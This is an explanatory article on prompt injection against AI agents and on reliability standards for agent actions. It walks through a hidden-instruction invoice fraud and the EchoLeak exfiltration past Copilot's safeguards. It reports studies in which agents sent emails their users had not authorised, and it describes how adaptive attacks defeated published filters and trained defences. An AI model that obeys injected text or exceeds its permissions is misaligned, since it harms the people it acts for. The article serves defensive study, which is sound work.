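# Reliability standards for AI agent actions when prompt-injection defences can fail

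## How hidden instructions take over an AI agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of the people it works for. The name dates from 2022. The attack has become more serious since then because companies now connect these models to mailboxes, bank accounts and file systems.

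A language model is a program that takes text and predicts what should come next, one small piece at a time. The text it is given for each prediction must fit in its context window, which has a limited length. In a business assistant, the window typically holds standing instructions from the operator (the organisation that runs the system), the user's request, any documents the software has fetched, and the results of earlier steps. The software joins these into one sequence.

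An agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can cause actions such as payments, messages or file changes. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a request to perform one named action with stated parameters, such as a payment with an amount and an account number. Ordinary software carries out the request and puts the result into the context window, and the model then writes its next request. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) describe a harmful action by an agent as an authorization failure, as distinct from the content failure that occurs when a chatbot says something harmful.

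Much of what an agent reads is untrusted content, meaning any text in the context window that neither the operator nor the user wrote. Web pages, emails and attached files are the obvious examples. Narisetty and colleagues also include tool results, the output of other agents, and the agent's own stored memory, because these may already contain an attacker's text.

### One invoice, from planted text to payment

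A company might use an agent as a purchasing assistant that reads 200 supplier emails and invoices a day. The agent can look up orders in the company's records, pay through a bank interface and send email. Its standing instructions are to pay each invoice that matches an order.

An attacker who knows the company's invoicing address sends an invoice that looks normal to a person. The file also contains a request to pay the sum to a new account, hidden from human readers by its position or colour.

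The hidden request has no effect until the assistant reaches that email in the day's batch. The software then extracts the text of the invoice, usually discarding colour and layout, so the hidden request looks like every other line. The request enters the context window alongside the operator's instructions and the details of a real order. The model predicts what should come next and, if the attack works, produces a payment call with the correct order number, the correct amount and the attacker's account. The surrounding software finds the call well formed, attaches the company's credentials and passes it to the bank, which pays. The confirmation returns to the context window and the assistant moves on to the next invoice. All of this happens without an employee clicking on anything or the attacker logging in to any of the company's systems.

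Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced this kind of attack as indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and against test applications built on GPT-4. They distinguished passive delivery, where the attacker leaves text on a web page and hopes an agent retrieves it, from active delivery, where the attacker sends the text to a target. Email is a form of active delivery, which suits a fraudster better because the fraudster can choose the victim and try repeatedly. They also pointed out that an assistant that can read and send email could spread the injected text to other people's assistants, as a computer worm does.

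Hiding the instructions helps an attacker but is not essential. When a company automates invoice processing so that employees don't have to read every invoice, a visible instruction can go unread as easily as a hidden one.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In a direct injection, the attacker's text arrives in the user's own message, while in an indirect injection it arrives through untrusted content and the user is normally the victim. Some attacks have features of both. Greshake and colleagues describe attackers who trick users into copying text from a website and pasting it into a chatbot, which puts the attacker's text in the user's own message. An employee could innocently do the same by pasting a supplier's message into the purchasing assistant.

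Jailbreaking and prompt injection are different attacks, although many people use the terms interchangeably, a habit that Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection, objected to. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines trusted and untrusted text (reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). The distinction matters for the purchasing assistant because paying invoices is its job, and no safety filter forbids it. A model that refuses every request for dangerous or offensive material could still send the money to the wrong account.

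### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure long before language models. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original case, at a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there (a program that translates source code) had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could also name a file where the compiler should write debugging output. When one user gave the name of the billing file, the operating system let the compiler write to it because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

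Each component had done what its designers intended. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and that of the user who ran it, with no way to keep them apart. The purchasing assistant has the same problem, because it pays with the company's authority but takes the account number from a document that a stranger wrote.

The compiler's code for writing debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler the extra permission. An AI assistant can become unsafe in the same way. One that only summarises invoices can mislead its readers, but it cannot move money. Once someone adds a payment tool, the same hidden sentence could cause the assistant to make a payment, even if the model is unchanged.

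Hardy could repair his compiler, but David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone can do the same for a language model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), he calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it has no built-in boundary between instructions and data.

Keeping an agent away from untrustworthy sources does not solve the problem either. text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks*, by an engineer who works on Microsoft's security products, considers whether a browser could block an agent from dangerous websites. Lists of known bad sites are always out of date, and reputable sites carry comments, advertisements and other text by outsiders. A list of approved senders for the purchasing assistant would have a similar weakness, since a criminal may have broken into a genuine supplier's mailbox.

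### What web scans have found

Two companies published evidence from live websites in the same week of April 2026. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month. Google's researchers matched pages against well-known injection phrases, used the company's Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and then checked the results by hand. They needed the later stages because most of the raw matches were harmless, many of them in articles about prompt injection.

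Much of what remained was mild: pranks, guidance for AI-written summaries, attempts to promote a business in AI search results, and text meant to keep AI agents off a site. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and others to delete files on the reader's machine. Google judged the malicious ones unsophisticated and thought most came from individuals running experiments or playing pranks. It also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the report gives no counts, so the scale is unclear. The archive also leaves out most social media.

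*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani of the security firm Forcepoint, describes ten injections found on live sites. Two of them involved money. One gave complete instructions for a $5,000 transfer through a payment service, and the other tried to steer an agent towards a donation link. Sewani calls the first a weaponized payload intended for immediate execution. That may be right about the intention, but the report documents planted text and does not show that any agent paid.

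Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the two reports and noted that neither team had found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint did see a hint of organisation, because several sites used the same wording, but a larger academic survey suggests that shared wording may often mean that website owners copy one another. The survey, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), examined 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Site operators had placed roughly 80% of these. Across a wider set that included two other sources, 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases, and the most common aims included protecting content from AI systems and detecting bots.

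Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked by having 13 models summarise affected pages in 5,200 trials. Compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. The injections were crude, and most were not written to steal anything. A fraudster targeting a particular company's money has reason to put more effort into writing them.

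All three investigations began with known phrases, so they would miss an injection in unfamiliar words. They also covered the public web, whereas the purchasing assistant's main exposure is email, which outside researchers cannot scan in the same way. Laboratory work partly fills that gap. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney reported in August 2026 on a Forcepoint test that placed hidden text in emails to one unprotected summarizer. The text hijacked every run, which shows that the route works against an undefended system but not how often attackers use it.

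### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a widely used product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity agency's database, rates the flaw's severity as critical, with a score of 9.3.

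*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Microsoft's Copilot. An outsider with no account at the target organisation sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about internal matters, Copilot retrieved the email along with company files. Instructions in the email led Copilot to write confidential details into a web address within its answer. The program displaying the answer then contacted that address automatically, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. The attack got past three Microsoft safeguards: a filter for injected text, a step that removed outside links from answers, and a restriction on which sites the display could contact.

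Researchers proved that EchoLeak, a prompt injection attack, could steal data from a real product, but Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral therefore slightly overstate the case when they call it the first known prompt injection weaponized to cause concrete data theft in a production system. Willison (2025) had already seen the attack's general form in a dozen products, each combining access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out.

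Copilot could not send email on its own, and a list of its tools would have shown no way to send company secrets to a stranger. The data left through an image that loaded automatically when the answer was displayed. Anyone drawing up rules for agents therefore has to count such side effects among the things an agent can do.

### What a reliability standard for actions is

A reliability standard for actions is a requirement on an agent's conduct that still holds when the model has been deceived. For example, the purchasing company might forbid payments to any account that an employee has not registered in advance, and give the assistant no means of registering one. Ordinary code can enforce this rule and refuse the payment even if the hidden request in the invoice completely persuades the model. A rule that the assistant must recognise fraudulent payment requests would not meet the standard,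 because whether it holds depends on the model and the attacker's wording.

Only the second rule is a reliability standard in this sense. The first is still worth pursuing, since a model that resists most injections will cause fewer incidents. But David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and to rely mainly on safeguards outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise points companies deploying agents to established controls such as isolated environments, minimal access rights and audit logs.

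Under such standards, actions should be bounded, reviewable and attributable. This means that fixed code limits the damage, someone can check or undo the action, and records show who authorised it and what influenced it. Even with the account rule, a deceived assistant could pay a registered supplier twice or email one supplier's prices to another. The company has to find further controls for those cases or accept them as residual risk, the risk that remains after all defences are in place. If it can do neither, David C suggests that the task may not be a good use for a language model.

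## Why no model can be relied on to ignore injected instructions

The purchasing assistant's model receives instructions and data as one sequence. Training makes it tend to follow some parts of that sequence over others, but nothing enforces this distinction. An attacker can therefore keep changing the wording until the model follows the injected instructions.

### One sequence of tokens

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In a standard model the embedding depends only on the token, so the word "pay" gets the same numbers whether it comes from the operator's standing instructions or a stranger's invoice. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, compared operators' instructions from public collections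 with 50,000 messages from users. Between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in the instructions also appeared in the users' messages, depending on which model family's token list they used.

Developers wrap each part of the sequence in role tags that label it as the operator's instructions, the user's message or the output of a tool. But the tags are themselves tokens in the sequence, and the model has to learn what they mean from examples. An attacker can also type the same tags into an invoice, unless the software strips them out.

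Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed with parameterised queries. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. Suppose a website looks up suppliers by pasting whatever name a visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change the command, perhaps so that it deletes records. With a parameterised query, the program first sends the command with a gap where the name will go. The database works out the structure of the command before putting the visitor's text into the gap as a value. The text cannot become part of the command, so nobody has to recognise whether it is malicious.

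Narisetty and colleagues explain why the fix for SQL injection does not work for language models. SQL has a grammar that lets a program tell commands from values, but ordinary language does not. "Send payment to the account below" is an instruction when an employee writes it and only information when it appears in a supplier's invoice. A language model also has no step at which the command becomes fixed. Its actions depend on the whole sequence, including the invoice.

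The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures and LinkedIn among the victims of SQL injection in the 2010s, when many websites had not dealt with the risk. A company could fix a vulnerable website by rewriting its queries, but it has no equivalent way to fix the model in a vulnerable agent.

### What training adds

Developers train models to give priority to the operator and user, and to treat tool output as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated whether models keep track of the tags that mark these roles. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal state. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.

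They then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, a model whose internals are open to inspection. They tagged the entire conversation as user text, but the style of the writing overrode the tag. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as its reasoning, with an average probability of 85%, against 2% for user text.

This confusion about roles affects what agents do. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak private data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier found the least confusion and 70% when it found the most. That correlation could have other causes, but another experiment gives stronger evidence that the confusion helps attacks succeed. Ye and colleagues inserted forged reasoning into prompts, then reworded it to remove the model's characteristic style while keeping the argument. The attack success rate fell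 from 61% to 10%.

Training also cannot cover every attack, however good the data. A developer can train on only a finite number of examples, while an attacker can express the same request in other languages, unusual encodings or any number of paraphrases. A model that behaves well on every training example may still follow an injected instruction whose wording was not in the training data. Attackers can automate the search for wording that works, and researchers who did so have broken many published defences. Since a model stays the same until its developer updates it, wording that works against one company using the model may well work against others.

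### Measuring the separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, gave the problem a formal definition. They treat a model g as a function with two inputs, an instruction s and some data d. They then add a short extra request x, the probe, to either the instruction or the data and compare the results:

separation(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

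Here D measures how much the two output distributions differ, and E is the average over many combinations of s, d and x. A model that simply joined its two inputs together would score zero, because the probe would have the same effect in either place.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, because it has too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore chose probes with a one-word answer that is unlikely to appear otherwise. In one test, the model has to judge the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the passage ends by asking for the name for a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has followed the probe. The practical separation score considers only the probes that the model answers when they are in the instructions, and measures the share of these that it does not answer when they are in the data. A utility score measures how often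 the model answers probes in the instructions, as it should.

They ran nine models on 9,160 such cases. They also tried three remedies. The first was choosing the best of several prompts that explain which text is data, the second was adding a short string of tokens found by an automated search, and the third was fine-tuning, which means further training of the finished model. Only the first was possible on the two GPT models. The table below omits the automated search, which raised the average separation of the seven open models only from 37.5% to 44.7%. Each cell gives separation first and utility second, in per cent.

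| Model | No remedy | Best prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 / 83.3 | 95.3 / 96.6 | not possible |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 / 36.7 | 92.4 / 15.3 | 95.0 / 30.1 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8 / 86.0 | 49.8 / 74.0 | 98.4 / 51.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 / 84.8 | 30.8 / 86.2 | 97.0 / 69.2 |
| Average of seven open models | 37.5 / 67.8 | 52.6 / 62.3 | 95.5 / 50.0 |

Fine-tuning made the models good at separating instructions from data, but worse at following instructions they should have followed. GPT-4 did well on both measures with a good prompt. The researchers treat that result cautiously because they had used GPT-4 to help write the test. GPT-4 also still followed hundreds of probes it should have ignored. Larger models were no better at separating instructions from data than smaller ones from the same family.

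These models are old, and the best models of 2026 resist injection much better. The probes were also harmless questions that nobody had optimised as attacks, so the scores measure ordinary confusion more than resistance to attack. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments can never prove separation impossible.

### When the task is to follow the document

An employee may tell an agent to "do what this ticket says". The agent then has to act on the instructions in the ticket, even though the ticket is untrusted content. A model that ignored every instruction it found in data could not do the job.

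*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email in which the sender requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Nothing in the email is hidden. The correct response depends on whether the approval is real, and an agent that disregards all such statements will wrongly refuse refunds that were approved.

The proof involves two situations that look the same to the agent. In one, the department head approved the refund, and in the other an attacker wrote the same words. Since the agent has identical information, it must pay with the same probability in both. Raising that probability helps the attacker, and lowering it blocks more genuine refunds. The argument would apply equally to a human clerk, because the difficulty is missing information. The proof assumes that the agent cannot tell the two situations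 apart, but it does not establish that such a pair will always exist. A digital signature, a question to the user or a check against company records may let the agent tell them apart.

Their experiments suggest that attackers can often create one. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write and revise emails aimed at an assistant running on the same model, whose user had authorised it only to read. Given up to three runs of 15 revisions, the attacker got the assistant to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the thread.

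Agents also made mistakes when nobody was attacking them. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined a task the agent was allowed to do with a message to an outsider that it was not allowed to send. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2 sent it in 12% of cases and the other two never did. Clear limits on what the agent may do are therefore worth writing down, although they don't guarantee that it will comply.

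Training a model to resist injected instructions did not help it judge what a user had permitted. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version trained in this way. When the user had authorised only reading, the original sent emails in about half of cases and SecAlign in more than 85%. Neither sent any email in response to a set of more conventional injections. The researchers suggest that SecAlign's training may have suppressed responses to text that looks like an injection, which would not teach it what a user has permitted.

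### What the impossibility theorems prove

Several papers offer mathematical proofs that certain kinds of protection cannot work. Their assumptions differ, and some concern jailbreaking rather than prompt injection.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) shows that, within its framework, if training makes a behaviour rare but does not eliminate it, some prompt will trigger it, and longer prompts can make it more likely. The paper's examples are jailbreaks, in which the attacker writes the user's message. The result suggests a similar risk from injection, because a purchasing assistant must be able to make payments, so training cannot eliminate that behaviour. But an attacker who plants an invoice controls only part of the prompt, and the existence of a dangerous prompt does not prove that controlling this part is enough.

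*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) deals with filters that sit outside a model and inspect its prompts or answers. It shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering out harmful content can be computationally intractable. This result too is about harmful content, so it does not apply to a rule that only compares an account number with a list.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no program that rewrites prompts before the model receives them can do all of the following: give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every prompt safe. The proof treats prompts as points in a continuous space, with a risk score that changes gradually across it. Only prompts that score below a threshold count as safe. A program that leaves all of these unchanged and gives similar prompts similar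 rewrites must also leave unchanged some prompts exactly at the threshold, which are not safe.

So some borderline prompts get through. The proof that clearly unsafe ones do too requires the risk score to rise steeply near the threshold. The theorem excludes many other defences, including training, changes to the model's design, filters that reject prompts outright, checks on outputs and human review. A version for finite sets of prompts, which doesn't need the continuous space, shows only that a fully effective program must turn some different prompts into the same one, as a program that deletes hidden text from invoices is designed to do. Despite the paper's title, the theorem is not specific to injection, because it scores each prompt as a whole, regardless of who wrote which part.

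Pant and colleagues address injection more directly, with a theorem about models that process trusted and untrusted text together, keep no unforgeable record of where each token came from, and make their own decisions about tool calls. They want those decisions never to depend on how someone has encoded untrusted text, though they may depend on what the text means.

Pant and colleagues start from the overlap between a model's internal representations of trusted and untrusted text. If both kinds of text are equally common, the best possible guess about a representation's origin has an error rate of ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Any overlap therefore means some errors. Single tokens overlap because trusted and untrusted text share a vocabulary. Pant and colleagues assume that the model's later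 internal states, which also reflect context, overlap too, and measurements on one small Llama model support this assumption. A model that cannot perfectly recover the origin of text has to rely on what it learned, and finite training cannot confirm that it will treat every possible encoding alike.

This is a good reason to think that nobody can certify such a model from its training record. The paper goes further and calls perfect prevention mathematically impossible, but that does not follow, because the model may still behave correctly in a case that training never checked. The property is also an imperfect proxy for resistance to injection, because a model that obeyed the hidden payment request in every encoding would satisfy it. In the paper's small test, two models refused the harmful request under all five attack techniques.

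The theorem does not cover systems in which something outside the model decides whether a tool call goes ahead. For such systems, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that an agent is secure, by the paper's definition, if, when it first reads untrusted content, it permanently loses the tools an injection could misuse. The proof holds however the model responds, but it has limits. For example, it covers only injections that each seek a single tool call on a schedule fixed in advance, and it excludes tools whose replies depend on the call. The rule would also hamper the purchasing assistant, which would lose its payment tool on opening the first invoice.

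### How far the public statements go

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He describes current remedies as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one.

OpenAI took a similar position in December 2025 in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which described its work to protect the Atlas browser's agent. Fortune (2025) quoted the company as saying that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In the next sentence, which Gizmodo also quoted, OpenAI said it was optimistic that a rapid cycle of finding and fixing attacks could keep reducing the real-world risk. Both organisations were making forecasts and did not claim to have proved them.

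The security writer Bruce Schneier was more definite, writing in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) that "preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case", but he added that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader objected that the paper Schneier linked to was about jailbreaks in prompts with no injected text. The reader accepted that it may always be possible to confuse models that take in one undifferentiated stream of tokens, but thought other designs were possible.

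Another reader replied that two parties who share a secret can always hide a message from an observer, so no filter could catch every injection. At most, this counts against filters that inspect text from outside the model, and it does not show that every possible model would obey the injections those filters miss. The first reader's objection is good, because the theorems above either concern something other than injection or leave out important kinds of design.

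The evidence supports the claim that nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will ignore injected instructions, which is more modest than Schneier's claim. Researchers have shown that a guarantee is impossible only for particular designs, or for situations where the agent lacks the information to tell a genuine request from a false one. Defences do not always fail. Narisetty and colleagues regard the missing guarantee as structural, but they note that some model-level defences keep attack success rates low against attackers who do not adapt to them. In the benchmark that prompted Schneier's post, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 only 2% of the time.

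### Models that mark data internally

Some researchers are trying to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model. In *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), the surrounding software marks which tokens are data, and the model applies a fixed rotation to their embeddings. As a result, "pay" in an invoice is represented by different numbers from "pay" in the operator's instructions. An attacker cannot forge this difference by changing the wording, because it depends on where the text came from.

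ASIDE raised scores on the separation test described earlier by 12 to 44 percentage points over ordinary versions of the same models. It also cut the average success rate of injections on every benchmark the researchers tried, from 14.7% to 4.9% on one and from 45% to 36% on another. They had not trained the models on any attacks, so the improvement probably came from the change in design.

Pant and colleagues describe ASIDE as the kind of separation their theorem calls for. But some attacks still succeed against it, so a model can fall outside the theorem and still be vulnerable. The rotation marks where each token came from, but the model still has to learn how to use that information, and data tokens still feed into the calculation that produces its next action.

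*Heads of Security* (2026) modifies a later stage, the attention mechanism, through which a model draws on other tokens as it processes each one. A small set of learned gates adjusts how much the model draws on trusted and untrusted tokens. An automated attack called RL-Hammer succeeded 97% of the time against the unprotected gpt-oss-20b and 85% against a version of SecAlign, but only 10% against the new design. An attacker with full access to the model's internals could still reach the same success rate as on the other models by using three times as much computing power. In the same tests, ASIDE, whose original tests had used single exchanges, scored only 10% for usefulness on tasks that involved tools.

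Other designs keep markers in the text but try to make them harder to fake. *LTBD* (2026) trains boundary markers whose effect comes from learned embeddings rather than their spelling. Attackers who knew the scheme and typed imitation markers gained almost nothing over a plain injection. However, the training data had included the same five kinds of imitation, so the test is only weak evidence of how the markers would handle new kinds of forgery. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes two stages of further training to make existing models take account of where text came from.

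A model that never followed instructions found in data could still pay the wrong person. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which an outsider disguises text as trusted data, such as an identifier or a record of where something came from. It reports exploitable flaws of this kind in browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, and in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A fraudster could attack the purchasing assistant this way by printing a different account number in the usual place on the invoice. The invoice would then contain no injected instruction for the model to ignore.

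## How filters and training work, and how adaptive attacks defeat them

A model-level defence is any defence whose outcome depends on a model's judgement. For example, the purchasing company can mark the text of invoices to show the model where the text came from, choose a model whose developer trained it to resist injection, or put a filter in front of the model. Most of these defences do well against attacks that researchers collected in advance, but much worse against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or revises with knowledge of the defence.

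### Marking untrusted text

The best-known way of marking text is Microsoft's spotlighting. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. In each, software marks the untrusted text before the model receives it, and the operator's instructions explain the marking and tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Delimiting puts a symbol at the start and end of the text. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so part of an invoice might read "total^due^by^30^June". Encoding rewrites the text in a scheme such as base64, which looks like gibberish to a person but which capable models can decode.

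Hines and colleagues tested these versions on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, delimiters roughly halved the attack success rate. Datamarking reduced it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, so they recommended it only for stronger models such as GPT-4. They did not recommend delimiters, because more effective versions were also easy to implement. They also noted that an attacker who learned the delimiter symbols could type them into a document.

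These results all come from one simple kind of attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) examined why spotlighting works, using a version that inserted a marker every eight characters in an email. The benefit came mainly from breaking up the tokens of the injected text, which made the model less likely to treat it as an instruction. If that explanation is right, spotlighting works more by disrupting particular wordings than by teaching the model where text came from, and an attacker can look for a wording that still works.

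### Training a hierarchy of instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) describes OpenAI's method for training models to rank their inputs. The operator's instructions come first, then the user's, then tool output. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise ignore it or refuse.

The training data had to teach both behaviours. For compatible instructions, the researchers took a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into pieces and placed the pieces at different ranks. They trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as though the lower-ranked text were absent. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting. To produce injections for web search results, they trained another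 model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for confusing the target.

The method made GPT-3.5 Turbo more robust on every attack test, by up to 63%. The model also resisted injections better in the output of tools other than the browser, which the training data had not covered. But it sometimes refused harmless requests that resembled attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks. Narisetty and colleagues cite later tests of the hierarchy on GPT-4o-mini, in which existing injections that had not been adapted to the defence succeeded 68% of the time on one benchmark and 75% on another.

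Hierarchy training also relies on the surrounding software to label text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a trained model gives more weight to anything under a privileged label. If a program files a supplier's email as part of the user's message, the training makes the model give more weight to any instructions an attacker has put in that email.

The method is still developing. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), no earlier published recipe used more than three or four ranks or penalised severe violations more heavily than minor ones during training. That difference in severity matters a great deal for an agent that can both send reminders and make payments.

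### Fine-tuning on attacks

Other researchers fine-tuned models on examples of injection. StruQ, short for structured queries, keeps the instruction and the data in separate parts of the prompt. Its developers inserted instructions into the data and trained the model to ignore them. SecAlign uses preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another for the same input. The preferred answer carries out the user's request, and the other obeys the injection.

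The developers of StruQ and SecAlign reported attack success rates near zero. Narisetty and colleagues summarise a later study in which Jia and colleagues attacked both methods with an automated search that uses a model's internal calculations to choose better tokens. The success rate rose to between 80% and about 100% against StruQ. Against SecAlign, it reached 46% on one benchmark and 88% on another. The developers had generated their training attacks from simple rules and some optimisation, and the new attacks were too different for the training to help.

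### Filters

A filter is a classifier meant to detect malicious text before the agent reads it. Developers typically build one by fine-tuning a small language model on harmless prompts and known attacks. The filter scores each document, and if the score is too high, software blocks the document or removes the suspicious part. Filters appeal to companies largely because adding one doesn't require changing the agent's model.

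An injection does not have to look suspicious. Hines and colleagues give the example of a polite request to transfer fifty dollars to a numbered account. Invoices are requests for payment too, so a filter strict enough to catch every fraudulent one would block legitimate ones and stop a company from paying its suppliers.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested twelve such published defences against a determined attacker (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The designers of most of the twelve had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

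The twelve fall into four groups:

- Prompting defences: spotlighting, prompt sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text) and RPO (which searches for a protective prompt).
- Trained models: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign.
- Filters: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Defences that rely on a secret: Data Sentinel and MELON.

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaking, so ten of the twelve are directly relevant to the purchasing assistant.

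The researchers used four attack methods, each of which repeatedly proposes attacks, scores them and revises the most promising ones. The gradient method, which they tried only on RPO, uses the model's internal calculations to choose tokens. In the reinforcement-learning method, an attacking model made five successive attempts in each of 32 sessions per target and was updated according to its scores. In the search method, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts and another model rated them from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries. In the fourth method, people competed to find successful attacks.

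They ran the search on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated office tools and some of the data contains injections. The table compares the search with the benchmark's own fixed attack. All figures are percentages, and the last column shows the share of ordinary user tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
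|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Testing a defence on that model with the fixed attack alone would therefore have produced a perfect score even if the defence had no effect.

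The other defences did no better. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in 100% of cases against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and 98% against RPO. Against StruQ, it often succeeded by imitating the operator's instructions.

Many successful injections presented the malicious action as a necessary part of the user's task. One defeated prompt sandwiching with a claim that company policy required adding a new person to the chat system before the agent could continue. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request, which does not help when the agent treats the malicious action as part of that request. Another injection got past the Protect AI filter with a claim that staff must log each calendar change by deleting a particular file. A filter that has only the text cannot check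 whether such a policy exists.

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from an injection. On Llama 3.3 70B, the attack search got past MELON 76% of the time without any information about how MELON works. With that information, it succeeded 95% of the time by adding a sentence that told any system summarising the text to disregard the malicious instructions, so the second run did not repeat the malicious tool calls.

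Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the document, and treats failure as a sign of injection. The successful attack redefined the task by describing sentiment analysis as a step in detecting spam. This changed what the target model did, but the document still passed the key test.

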